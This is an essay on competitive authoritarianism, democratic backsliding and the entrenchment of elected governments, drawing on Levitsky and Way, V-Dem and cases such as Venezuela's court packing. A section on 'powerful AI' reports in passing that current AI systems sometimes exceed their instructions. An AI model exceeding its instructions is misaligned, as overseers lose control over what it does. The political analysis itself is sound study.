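# How elected majorities entrench themselves, and what powerful AI would change

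## Competitive authoritarianism and democratic backsliding

Competitive authoritarianism is a form of government in which opposition parties compete in real elections, and sometimes win them, but the incumbent party or leader abuses the state so heavily that the contest is unfair. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by those who hold office, usually by legal steps. Backsliding does not always lead to competitive authoritarianism, because some democracies recover, and many competitive authoritarian regimes grew out of dictatorships rather than democracies. Since the late 1990s, however, several countries, including Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary, have moved from democracy to competitive authoritarianism under governments that first came to power by winning a free election. Those governments used their majorities to make themselves harder to remove than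 their public support would explain, which is usually called entrenchment.

### A contest that is real but unfair

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way coined the term "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002, with countries such as Serbia, Kenya and Peru in mind. Their first attempt was "contested autocracy", which Way's academic adviser misremembered as "competitive authoritarianism", according to NPR's *Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'* (2026).

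In *The Rise of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2002), Levitsky and Way identified four arenas in which an opposition can still hurt a competitive authoritarian government: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media. Elections matter most, because the government cannot settle the result in advance. Oppositions won in Nicaragua in 1990, Zambia in 1991 and Kenya in 2002. A legislature can investigate or impeach, a court can annul a decree, and an independent newspaper can print what state television leaves out, even if only an urban minority reads it. The arenas also depend on one another. In Belarus in 1996, President Lukashenka's opponents in parliament began to impeach him, but the constitutional court stopped the process, and he went on to consolidate an autocracy.

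Levitsky and Way later gave the fullest definition in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), which added a reasonably level playing field to the usual requirements of a democracy (free elections, votes for all adults, civil liberties, and no general or cleric with power over the elected government). They added it because much of the tilting happens between elections, when election observers tend to miss it, and because much of it violates no recognised liberty. For example, it is hard to say whose rights have suffered when a friend of the ruling party buys a newspaper, though a government that closed the same newspaper would plainly be attacking free speech.

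Every democracy gives the side in office some advantage, so Levitsky and Way call the field uneven only if the government widely abuses state institutions for party ends, and this abuse systematically favours the incumbent and seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete. The handicap can involve money, media access or the law. Mexico's 1994 election was technically clean, yet the ruling party admitted to spending 13 times as much as the two main opposition parties combined. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, private television stations received up to $1.5 million a month from the intelligence service for limiting their coverage of the opposition.

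In a full dictatorship, unlike a competitive authoritarian regime, the opposition has no legal route to power. China holds no national multiparty elections, and Kazakhstan after the Cold War held elections whose winner everybody knew beforehand. Officials in a competitive authoritarian regime cannot be sure they will win. A military coup is the illegal and usually sudden removal of the executive by soldiers or other insiders, whereas in backsliding the executive stays in office and is the one who weakens democracy.

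Competitive authoritarianism is hardest to distinguish from a democracy in which a dominant party keeps winning fairly. In Botswana, the Botswana Democratic Party governed for nearly six decades. Levitsky and Way called the country's voting and counting reasonably clean, but still classed it as competitive authoritarian because of unequal access to money and media and partisan use of the state. Other scholars have counted it as a democracy for more than fifty years. The party lost in 2024 and left office peacefully, but this does not settle the disagreement, because an unfair government can also lose under Levitsky and Way's definition. Whether a party keeps winning or eventually loses is therefore weak evidence of whether elections are fair, and one has to examine the conditions under which parties compete.

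Competitive authoritarianism has also proved durable. In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2020) revisited the 35 regimes they had placed in the category for 1990–95. By 2019, fifteen were democracies, fifteen were competitive authoritarian and five had become full autocracies. New entrants brought the world total of competitive authoritarian regimes to 32. Some of the newcomers were former dictatorships that had loosened, but Hungary, Turkey and Bolivia were democracies that had decayed.

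### Why backsliding proceeds by law

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the term for any weakening or removal, led by the state, of the institutions that sustain a democracy. That is broad enough to take in coups, and she breaks it into six varieties. Three of them had become rarer since the Cold War: the classic open-ended coup, the "self-coup" in which an elected president suspends the constitution outright, and blatant fraud on election day. What had grown more common was subtler manipulation of elections long before the vote, and a process she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time. (Her sixth variety, the coup whose makers promise early elections, had come to make up most successful coups.)

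Executive aggrandizement is the kind of backsliding that matters for entrenchment, and its defining feature is legality. Each change either goes to a vote or comes as a decree from a freely elected official, so the government can present it as the will of the people. In 2007, for example, 82 per cent of voters in Ecuador approved President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly. The assembly then forced Congress into permanent recess and took over lawmaking. Because the assembly had so much public backing, its opponents had to justify limiting its power.

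The legal route also appeals to incumbents because it needs no soldiers and works through existing courts and legislatures, once supporters hold a majority in them. Some of the changes also have merit. Bermeo notes that many early measures of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey targeted military and civilian elites with poor democratic records, and that even critics saw a democratising side to them. His party's majority passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. When change comes through so many laws, democracy does not end on a single day, so the opposition has no obvious moment to call for street protests and must repeatedly decide whether a particular law is worth provoking a crisis over.

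Roberts, Bunce and colleagues, in *Global Challenges to Democracy*, call the underlying problem a "winner's dilemma". Backsliding comes from winners who turn a temporary hold on office into a lasting advantage over their competitors. Theorists of democracy had mostly worried about losers, who might refuse to accept a result.

The table lists seven governments that recur in this literature. Its last column shows how *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies each one, using data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. In the report, an "electoral autocracy" is a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short on the freedoms needed to make them fair. This category is broader than competitive authoritarianism, since it also includes Russia, which Levitsky and Way regard as fully authoritarian.

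| Country | Government | Elected | Vote share | V-Dem class at end of 2025, and any removal by voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Hugo Chávez, then Nicolás Maduro | 1998 | 56% | Electoral autocracy; fully authoritarian for Levitsky and Way |
| Turkey | Justice and Development Party (Erdoğan) | 2002 | 34% | Electoral autocracy |
| Hungary | Fidesz (Viktor Orbán) | 2010 | 53% | Electoral autocracy; voted out in April 2026 |
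| Georgia | Georgian Dream | 2012 | 55% | Electoral autocracy |
| India | Bharatiya Janata Party (Narendra Modi) | 2014 | 31% | Electoral autocracy |
| Poland | Law and Justice | 2015 | 38% | Electoral democracy; voted out in 2023 |
| El Salvador | Nayib Bukele | 2019 | 53% | Electoral autocracy |

The vote shares are rounded official results, for the president in Venezuela and El Salvador and for the party or its alliance elsewhere. The year is that of the election that began this period in office; Fidesz, Law and Justice and the Bharatiya Janata Party had all governed before. Only four of the seven governments began with more than half the vote.

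### Measuring the decline

V-Dem uses the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to build indices that run from 0 to 1 and have margins of error. Nord and colleagues use the electoral democracy index to decide which countries are becoming more or less democratic. A yearly change of more than 0.01 marks the start of a possible episode, and if the changes add up to more than 0.1 within several years, the country counts as "autocratizing" or "democratizing". They treat smaller changes as noise.

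By this method, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were democratizing. The world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Because many countries are close to the dividing line, the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

The count of 44 includes autocracies that became harsher, so it is not a count of collapsing democracies. It leaves out Turkey because V-Dem regards the country's slide as finished, having ended in a stable autocracy. The size of the global decline depends on how countries are weighted. If each country counts equally, liberal democracy has fallen about 10 per cent from its 2012 peak, back to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen 30 per cent from its 2003 peak, back to its 1978 level, and India accounts for a good part of the difference.

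A deeper objection is that the experts who score countries may have changed their standards over time, as Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 work that Roberts and colleagues discuss. After years of alarming news, an expert might give a lower mark to conduct that would have drawn no comment in 2000, and the index would then fall even though nothing else had changed. Little and Meng turned instead to indicators that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They concluded that democracy's advance has levelled off.

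Researchers from V-Dem replied that such indicators are less objective than they look and cover only part of what democracy means. Their objection is especially strong against the use of election defeats. Levitsky and Way had argued since 2010 that turnover is no proof of democracy, and the abuses they describe, such as a tax inspection of an opposition donor or the purchase of a television station by a government ally, are hard to detect from election results. V-Dem's own figures are consistent with this, since freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025 and the quality of elections in 22. If the decline is mainly in areas that only informed judgement can assess, studies that rely solely on hard counts will tend to miss it.

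But that does not prove the coders' standards have stayed fixed. Freedom House's 2024 report recorded an eighteenth straight year of global decline, but Freedom House also relies on judgement, so its agreement with V-Dem is only partly independent confirmation. The dispute is mostly about the world average. Few of those involved doubt that backsliding happened in Hungary and Turkey, and Little and Meng wrote that where and how backsliding happens is arguably the more important question.

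### The classification of the United States

Levitsky and Way never expected to apply their term "competitive authoritarianism" to the United States. Democracy Digest's *Competitive authoritarianism ‘inching westward’* reports that they had earlier held that wealthy Western democracies have strong "antibodies": solid courts, a large private sector, and oppositions with money and organisation. These make it much harder for a government to gain an unfair advantage over its opponents than in Kenya or Venezuela.

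In *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) now argue that the United States became competitive authoritarian in 2025, during Donald Trump's second term, and that it moved faster and further than Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela or India did in their first year. They point to the replacement of career officials at the Justice Department and the FBI with loyalists, followed by actual or threatened investigations of dozens of the president's critics. Trump also ordered an investigation of ActBlue, the platform through which many Democrats raise money. Much of their case rests on how others reacted. Several large donors held back, and the share of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in which big law firms represented the plaintiffs fell from roughly 75 per cent in his first term to 15 per cent in 2025. They maintain that all this is reversible, and cite the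 Democrats' success in the elections of November 2025 as evidence that the opposition can still win.

Other scholars say the United States remains very much a democracy. According to NPR, they argue that people protest and criticise the president freely, and that the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel is still on the air although Trump has repeatedly called for his dismissal. There is also a statistical argument. Adam Przeworski, a leading scholar of democratic breakdown, once put the odds of a breakdown in a country as rich as the United States at 1 in 1.8 million per year, though he also questioned how well the past predicts the future.

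Nord and colleagues take a position between these camps. They find that the speed of the American decline is unprecedented in modern history, and that the index of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in a single year, but that the electoral parts of their measure have been stable so far. They therefore move the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, which still counts as a democracy on their scale. It is close enough to the boundary that it might still belong in the higher class.

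The disagreement is largely about one condition of the 2010 test, whether the opposition has been *seriously handicapped*. There is strong evidence that the administration has used state agencies against opponents, but the effect is less clear. The opposition has lost donors and lawyers, yet it does not look crippled, since it is still winning elections a year into the process. The label "competitive authoritarian" therefore seems premature, though there is little doubt that the country is moving in that direction.

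As of early October 2026, the midterm elections had not taken place. They were due on 3 November and would be fought partly on redrawn district maps. A Democratic victory would be compatible with either view, for the reason Botswana illustrates. Better evidence will be whether candidates could raise money and reach voters without fear of reprisal, and whether the losers accept the count.

### What "powerful AI" means

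Competitive authoritarian regimes stay competitive partly because many of their governments lack the organisation and coercive capacity to shut the opposition out, which Levitsky and Way call "pluralism by default". Powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the desk work of officials, analysts and propagandists at or above human level, could affect that limit. This work includes reading files, matching records, drafting laws and charges, monitoring the press, and writing to voters individually. The systems of late 2026 do many of these tasks well when the task is short and clearly specified, and they can complete some longer computer work with little help. They remain unreliable over long assignments and sometimes exceed their instructions, and a ministry that used them would still need people to check the results and take responsibility for them. Powerful AI in this sense is therefore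 not yet available, though several of the abilities it requires are close. For each tool of entrenchment, such AI could lower the cost, make the coverage more complete, or make the result harder for a later government to reverse, and it may have one of these effects without the others.

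## When majority rule becomes entrenchment

Governments that weaken courts, regulators and electoral commissions usually defend themselves by citing their majority. But "majority" can mean at least five different things, and a government that has one kind may well lack the others.

### What "majority support" can mean

The weakest claim is a plurality, meaning more votes than any other party. In Turkey in 2002, the Justice and Development Party won 34 per cent of the vote but took 363 of the 550 seats, because a 10 per cent threshold shut out all but one of its rivals.

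A majority of votes can bring less power than that plurality did. Hugo Chávez won 56 per cent of the vote in Venezuela's presidential election of December 1998, but his allies held only about a third of the seats in the Congress elected a month earlier.

A party can also win a majority of seats without winning the most votes. In 2012 the Republicans kept their majority in the US House of Representatives with 1.4 million fewer votes than the Democrats. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, cite research suggesting that the way district boundaries were drawn helped the Republicans.

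A government with a supermajority of seats, often two thirds, can rewrite the constitution, and it can keep that supermajority even after its share of the vote falls. Hungary's Fidesz won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in 2010. In 2014, under an electoral law it had written, it won only 45 per cent of the vote but kept two thirds of the seats.

High approval, by contrast, gives a leader no power. Michelle Bachelet left Chile's presidency in 2010 with approval above 80 per cent, but the constitution barred her from standing for a second consecutive term, and her coalition's candidate lost.

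### The majoritarian argument

Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, describe how incumbents present the removal of checks as an improvement to democracy. Chávez spoke of a corrupt elite that had stolen the oil wealth of ordinary Venezuelans. The Justice and Development Party claimed to be fighting for survival against a "deep state", and Donald Trump used the same phrase for officials who resisted his policies. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

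1. The voters chose this government.
2. The bodies that obstruct it are unelected.
3. In a democracy, what the voters choose should prevail over what unelected officials prefer.
4. Therefore, removing those bodies, or taking control of them, makes the country more democratic.

The argument has enough merit that each premise deserves testing. Unelected bodies do sometimes protect an old elite, and Somer and McCoy observe that opponents who defend existing institutions tend to overlook how badly some of those institutions need reform.

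That the voters chose the government is true in some sense of every elected government. But the conclusion requires a choice that still holds, and an election result only records what people wanted on one day. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who helped to draft his country's constitution of 1920, defended majority rule in *The Essence and Value of Democracy* on the ground that it lets as many people as possible live under laws they agree with. People change their minds, so this defence works only while the minority is able to become the majority. If last year's majority could fix the government in place, voters who had since changed sides would be stuck with a decision they now reject, perhaps along with most of their fellow citizens. (Kelsen was so strict about this that he opposed using force even against a majority that wanted to end democracy, a view that later defenders of party bans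 rejected.)

The premise that the checks are unelected is often false. In Ecuador, for example, voters had elected the Congress that Correa's assembly sent into recess. The premise is usually true of courts, and John Hart Ely, an American constitutional lawyer, took it seriously in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He agreed that judges should not overrule legislators merely because they think a policy unwise. But he thought judges could intervene when those in power block political change in order to stay there, because elected officials have a stake in the outcome and judges who never face the voters are better placed to decide. On this view, an unelected court should hesitate to strike down a minimum wage but is well suited to review an electoral map.

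Ely's line is hard to apply. Levinson and Sachs note that US Supreme Court justices long regarded partisan map-drawing as a constitutional problem but did not agree on a standard for judging it. In 2019 the Court ruled that federal judges should not hear such claims at all. An incumbent can also reply that the judges are left over from an earlier majority. This is sometimes true, because a coalition that expects to lose office has good reason to move decisions to judges who share its views. A new government that attacks such a court may be undoing entrenchment, but that depends largely on what it puts in the court's place and whether the new judges are independent of it or owe it their careers.

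The remaining premise is that the voters' choice should prevail. Przeworski defined democracy in 1991 as "a system in which parties lose elections", and Roberts and colleagues start from this definition. By this definition, a reform that removes the risk of losing cannot make a country more democratic, however many people voted for it. Przeworski argued that losers accept defeat because they expect another chance, and have less reason to accept it once that chance has gone. But the prospect of another contest also gives those in office a reason to tilt it in advance, which is the "winner's dilemma". Przeworski thought that dispersed powers and civic opposition could contain this. However, a disciplined party can win both the executive and the legislature and then fill the courts, after which the formal separation of powers may not restrain it.

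It is also not quite enough that parties lose elections. Levinson and Sachs imagine an Ohio in which the Republicans take the vote away from poor people. The Democrats lose for a while, then move their platform towards the richer electorate that remains and begin to win again. Both parties now lose elections, but the poor have not regained any influence. Kelsen's condition handles this case better, because people without a vote cannot join a new majority.

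So the majoritarian argument has force against a body that only blocks a government's policies, but it fails against one that protects voters' ability to remove the government. Many institutions, especially constitutional courts, do both, which is why the argument persuades as many people as it does.

### Formal and functional entrenchment

Levinson and Sachs apply the idea of entrenchment to both policies and parties. Either can last without being entrenched. The law against murder, for example, lasts because nobody wants to repeal it.

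Formal entrenchment uses the legal rules that govern political change, such as those on who may vote, how districts are drawn, how a law can be repealed and how a constitution can be amended. For example, a simple majority might pass a statute that can be repealed only by a two-thirds vote.

Functional entrenchment changes the political forces around those rules rather than the rules themselves. A government can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republicans cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. A government can also change who belongs to the political community, such as through immigration policy or the admission of new states, or hand decisions to an agency, court or international body that is likely to stay sympathetic. Levinson and Sachs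 borrow a more mundane example, in which a council wants to keep bicycles out of a park but can't pass an unrepealable ban, so it replaces the concrete paths with gravel.

Formal and informal entrenchment can substitute for each other. A coalition that wants lasting climate rules could try to amend the constitution or tilt election laws in its favor, but it could also create a market in emissions permits, giving firms that hold permits a reason to defend the scheme. Courts mostly police formal entrenchment. This helps explain why so much recent democratic backsliding has involved the ownership of television stations and the funding of civil groups, which can change without any change to election rules.

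The functional category has no obvious boundary. Almost any policy that pleases a government's supporters makes that government slightly harder to beat, and Levinson and Sachs concede that the line between entrenchment and normal politics begins to blur. It helps to separate the entrenchment of policies from the entrenchment of incumbents. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security, the American state pension, so that no later politician could scrap it, and its recipients became an organised and powerful lobby in its defence. His party still lost the presidency in 1952. Democracies live with a good deal of policy entrenchment, but a government that cannot be removed is a danger whatever its policies are.

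Another difficulty is that Levinson and Sachs take voters' preferences as given, however they came about. Suppose a government controls most of the news and voters like it as a result. Because its support explains its victories, it would not count as entrenched on their account, which seems wrong. A better account would compare its victories with the support it would have if its rivals could reach voters on roughly equal terms, although nobody can measure that support exactly.

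### Why voters accept it

Voters might stop a government that begins to entrench itself. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how many Americans would do so even if it meant giving up something else they wanted. In August and September 2018, they gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 1,691 a series of 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' age, race, profession, party and policies varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as supporting a district map that would give their party ten extra seats despite a decline in the polls, or wanting the governor to ignore rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. The other candidate had a dull position of similar length, such as having served on a scheduling committee. Because everything else varied at random,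 any average difference in support came from the undemocratic position.

Across all these pairs, it reduced a candidate's share from 50 to 38.3 per cent, a loss of 11.7 points. But many of the pairs did not resemble an American election, because they could set two Republicans against each other or put a Republican to the left of a Democrat. So Graham and Svolik narrowed the comparison to contests between the parties in which the Republican stood to the right on both economic and social policy. The loss fell to 3.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5, so the true penalty could be zero or much larger than 3.5 points.

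The 3.5-point figure covers all voters, so it does not show how people respond when their own party's candidate has an undemocratic position. When neither candidate had such a position, 63.1 per cent of respondents backed their own party's candidate. When their own candidate had one, 54.8 per cent did so, which means that about 13 per cent of those who would otherwise have supported their party defected. Among respondents who would otherwise have crossed over to the other party's candidate, 34 per cent did not do so when that candidate had an undemocratic position.

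Graham and Svolik explain this as a trade-off, and write the value of candidate j to voter i as

uᵢⱼ = −Σₖ aₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² − δMⱼ

Here xᵢₖ is the policy the voter wants on issue k, xⱼₖ is the candidate's policy, and aₖ is how much the voter cares about that issue. Mⱼ is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if not, and δ is how much the voter minds. With a single issue, voters in a band around the midpoint between the two platforms choose the more democratic candidate, whichever side that candidate is on. The band's width is δ / (a|x₁ − x₂|). Doubling the distance between the candidates halves the band, so fewer voters put democracy first even though they all value it as much as before.

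The experiment fitted this pattern. When the candidates' policies were the same or their differences cancelled out, 15.9 per cent of respondents abandoned the undemocratic candidate. That share fell substantially as the candidates' policies diverged.

Responses to invented candidates are weak evidence of how people vote in real elections, so Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 election in Montana. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter the day before the vote, when most absentee voters had already returned their ballots. By comparing absentee and election-day voters across 87 precincts, they estimated that the assault lowered his support among election-day voters by 3.6 points. He lost support in moderate precincts but little or none in strongly Republican ones, and he won the election. The case suggests that the reluctance to punish one's own side extends beyond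 surveys, although assaulting a reporter is not an attack on the electoral system.

A rival explanation is that voters fail to punish a violation because they do not see it as one. *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, a candidate-choice experiment in Poland by Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen, found that people with a less liberal idea of democracy tolerated violations more readily, while those with a strongly liberal idea punished them, even when their own party was responsible. Failure to recognize violations cannot be the main explanation in the American experiment, because the vast majority of Graham and Svolik's respondents had rated the same practices as undemocratic a few weeks earlier. The two explanations can also work together. If voters half believe that judges obstruct the popular will, they see less to lose in voting for a candidate who ignores those judges.

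Governments can add to the confusion by bundling harmful changes with popular ones. In 2010 Turkish voters faced a single package of 26 constitutional amendments. Most were welcome reforms, but a few opened the judiciary to government loyalists. Some democrats voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Others, according to Somer and McCoy, distrusted the government but still voted yes because they feared that a defeat would make it more authoritarian. The package passed with 58 per cent. Voters in that position are guessing at a government's intentions from incomplete evidence rather than trading democracy for a tax cut, and reasonable people guess differently.

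### Three hard cases

Nayib Bukele won re-election in El Salvador in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature. Polls had shown similar approval for years, largely because murders had fallen sharply. Rule changes cannot explain a margin that large, so the landslide alone is poor evidence of entrenchment. But he could stand only because judges his legislative majority installed in 2021 had set aside a constitutional ban on immediate re-election. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits, lengthened the term from five years to six and ended run-off elections. He had not needed these changes to win, but if his support drops to 40 per cent, the end of run-offs could let him beat a divided opposition with more votes in total. A popular government can therefore entrench itself long before the effect shows in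 election results, because entrenchment concerns what would happen if its support fell.

When Roosevelt proposed adding justices to the Supreme Court in 1937, he had just won 61 per cent of the vote, and his party held more than three quarters of the seats in both houses of Congress. The Court had struck down several of his main economic laws, and by Ely's standard he had a fair complaint, since those rulings had little to do with keeping elections open. But he had not put the plan before the voters in 1936, and the Senate refused to pass it despite its huge Democratic majority. A court that a president can enlarge whenever it rules against him cannot be relied on to protect his opponents at the next election. The plan would have helped a real majority get its policies, but although it was not itself entrenchment, it would have made entrenchment easier by removing a safeguard that later majorities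 might need.

Sweden's Social Democrats led the government from 1932 to 1976, apart from a few months in 1936, mostly because they were popular. They won more than half the vote in only two parliamentary elections in that time, but seats broadly followed votes, most newspapers opposed them, and they left office when they lost in 1976. They also benefited from a mild form of functional entrenchment. Until 1970 Sweden had an indirectly elected upper chamber whose slow turnover preserved the results of older elections. Trade unions ran the unemployment insurance funds, which encouraged workers to join unions, and many union branches enrolled their members in the party collectively. But these advantages never stopped the opposition from organising or reaching voters, and the Social Democrats agreed to abolish the upper chamber that had favoured them.

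### The three tests

Judging whether powerful AI would strengthen a tool of entrenchment requires comparing the same government with and without the AI. Its legal powers and public support have to be the same in both cases, because otherwise the effects of a supermajority could be mistaken for the effects of AI. The comparison should also include what courts, journalists and opposition parties could do with similar systems.

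AI makes a tool *easier to use* if the incumbent can achieve the same effect with less money, labour or political risk, including the work of checking the output and repairing mistakes. The saving has to be in something that was scarce. If a government wants to read the accounts of ten thousand associations and has twenty inspectors, a system that reads them reliably makes inspection easier in this sense. A system that drafts a court-packing bill in a minute does not make court-packing easier, because governments already had people to draft such bills but lacked the votes to pass them.

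AI makes a tool *more complete* if it helps the tool reach a larger share of the people or organisations it targets, and this further weakens the opposition's ability to compete. Greater volume is not enough, because a government gains nothing by sending a million more messages to people who ignore them, and it may lose ground if it wrongly penalises its own supporters. Answering yes requires evidence that fewer of the intended targets escape. Accuracy may matter less to an incumbent than to an honest administrator, since a false accusation can still keep an opponent occupied until after the election.

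AI makes the result *harder to reverse* if a successor who wins an election fairly would need more votes, time, money or expertise to undo it than if the same measure had been adopted without AI. Levinson and Sachs judge how entrenched something is against two baselines, which are whether a present majority could change it by the usual means and whether it is harder to undo than it was to create. The two can give different answers. If a government with two thirds of the seats passes a law that only two thirds can repeal, the law is no harder to undo than it was to create, but an ordinary majority still cannot repeal it. The answer to this test is a clear yes if it holds on both baselines. Where they differ, whoever applies the test has to specify which one they are using.

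Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert 2017) ranks entrenched provisions from provisional to permanent, and practical obstacles to reversal can be ranked the same way. A new government can switch off a surveillance program in an afternoon. Replacing a civil service that was dismissed after the program made it redundant could take years. No government can make officials, or anyone with a leaked copy of the data, forget what the program revealed about people's private lives.

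## Packing courts and replacing constitutions

A constitutional court rules on whether a government's other changes are lawful, so a government that wants to entrench itself has a reason to take control of the court early. It can then also use the court to remove limits on its power. Levitsky and Way describe how packed courts in Nicaragua in 2009, and later in Honduras, set aside constitutional bans on presidential re-election. The Honduran president who benefited, Juan Orlando Hernández, had packed the court himself a few years earlier, when he led the legislature. Lifting such a ban through a court ruling can seem less self-serving than having legislators lift it for their own leader, because the ruling looks like ordinary law. David Landau and Rosalind Dixon argue in *Abusive Judicial Review* that the legitimacy courts provide makes undemocratic steps harder to detect and respond to,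 at home and abroad.

### Four ways to capture a court

The most familiar method is to add seats and fill them. Venezuela's 1999 constitution created a Supreme Court of 20 justices, each with a single 12-year term, and required a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly to impeach one. By early 2004, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Courts*, lawyers believed that the court was evenly split between allies and opponents of Hugo Chávez. The split mattered because the opposition was petitioning for a referendum to recall him. The electoral authority had rejected 876,017 of the 2.7 million signatures, leaving too few to trigger the referendum. The court's electoral chamber restored the signatures, but a week later the constitutional chamber, where Chávez's allies had a majority, overruled it.

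In May 2004 the government's slim majority in the assembly passed a law enlarging the court to 32 justices. Supporters cited the justices' workload, but the law added two justices to each of the six chambers, and the justices Human Rights Watch interviewed said most chambers were keeping up with their cases. If a nominee failed three times to win a two-thirds vote in the assembly, a simple majority was enough on the fourth. A simple majority could also "nullify" a sitting justice's appointment, on grounds as vague as a public attitude that undermined the court's prestige. Within weeks the three justices behind the rulings that had most angered the government were gone. One had been removed by nullification and two had resigned. In December the governing coalition filled their seats and the 12 new ones with allies, and over the next few years the enlarged court fired hundreds of lower-court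 judges.

The constitution required a two-thirds vote to change a law of this kind, but Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault* records that the coalition passed the law by a simple majority. The constitutional chamber was responsible for enforcing the requirement, but Chávez's allies already controlled the chamber.

Hungary's Fidesz had a two-thirds majority in parliament, so it could change the rules for the Constitutional Court without breaking any. Before 2010, a parliamentary committee with members from every party nominated the court's judges, so the government and the opposition had to agree on them. Fidesz let the governing side nominate alone, removed most budget and tax laws from the court's review, and in 2011 enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. By 2013 it had chosen most of the judges.

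In the ordinary courts, Fidesz instead lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. The change took effect in 2012 and forced out more than 270 judges and prosecutors within a year, many of them in senior posts. The government said it was bringing judges into line with the general pension age. In November 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such an abrupt change was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary then offered the judges reinstatement or compensation, but it had already filled most of the senior posts, and many judges took the compensation. When Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges in 2018, the EU court ordered a halt within months. The judges went back to work, largely because the order came before the government had replaced them.

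Dismissing judges is even faster. Nayib Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's legislature in February 2021, exactly two thirds. On 1 May, the day the new legislature first met, the party and its allies removed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber with 64 votes, and then the attorney general. The constitution allowed two thirds of the legislature to dismiss these judges, but only for causes already specified in law, and the legislators gave the judges no hearing. The judges ruled their removal unconstitutional that night, while the police escorted their replacements into the building. Four months later the new judges issued the ruling that allowed Bukele to stand again.

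A government can also refuse to seat judges chosen by the previous majority. In October 2015 Poland's outgoing parliament elected five judges to the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal, shortly before an election that the governing party was likely to lose. Two of the five were for seats that would not become vacant until after the new parliament had met, so the old majority had exceeded its authority. President Andrzej Duda, who came from Law and Justice, swore in none of the five. Law and Justice then won 235 of the 460 seats in parliament, declared all five elections void and chose five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of these just after midnight on 3 December. Later that day the Tribunal ruled that three of the original five were validly elected, but Duda never seated them. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a Tribunal panel that included one of the judges chosen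 in their place was not a lawful tribunal.

### Roosevelt's defeat and Mexico's elected judges

Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan resembled Venezuela's law in form. The bill would have let him name an extra justice for each one over 70 who did not retire, six at the time, and he too said at first that the judges were overworked. *Court-Packing in Venezuela* (Mariner, 2004) drew the comparison as the Venezuelan law took effect. Mariner quotes a Senate committee with a Democratic majority, which condemned Roosevelt's bill as ["a needless, futile and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle"]. The full Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20.

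Roosevelt had more than enough Democrats in the Senate to pass the bill, but he did not control them. Many owed their seats to local party organisations, and some Southerners already distrusted his programme. The Court had also begun to uphold his economic laws that spring, which made the plan look unnecessary. A supermajority therefore helps a leader only if its members vote as the leader wants. A leader also does not always need one. Carlos Menem enlarged Argentina's Supreme Court from five justices to nine in 1990 by an ordinary law. Human Rights Watch's *Court Packing Law Threatens Venezuelan Democracy* (2004) reports that Alberto Fujimori went further in Peru, firing judges en masse and denying tenure to others.

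Mexico's 2024 judicial reform is harder to classify. The governing party, Morena, and its allies had won roughly 55 per cent of the vote and 73 per cent of the seats in the lower house. They amended the constitution so that voters would elect all judges, and they cut the Supreme Court from 11 members to nine. In June 2025 voters filled the whole Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judgeships. Supporters said that the old judiciary was remote and full of judges' relatives, and that voters had just backed a coalition that campaigned on the reform. Electing judges also addresses the common complaint that they have no mandate.

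But turnout was only 13 per cent. Committees from the three branches of government chose who could stand, and Morena controlled two of those branches. The rules barred parties from campaigning, so most voters knew little about the candidates, and leaflets circulated with lists of names to vote for, which included all nine winners of Supreme Court seats. Mexico could have introduced elected judges gradually, as terms expired, so that one dominant coalition couldn't shape the entire Supreme Court at once. Its decision not to do so makes it reasonable to suspect capture, though how the new judges rule in cases the government badly wants to win will be better evidence.

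### How Venezuela replaced its constitution in 1999

A government that dislikes its constitution as well as its court may try to replace both. In plebiscitary constitutional replacement, a popular leader uses a referendum to bypass the institutions that the existing constitution puts in charge of amendment. Venezuela's 1961 constitution required both houses of Congress to approve any change, and Chávez's allies held only about a third of the seats. The constitution also did not provide for a constituent assembly, a body elected to write a new constitution.

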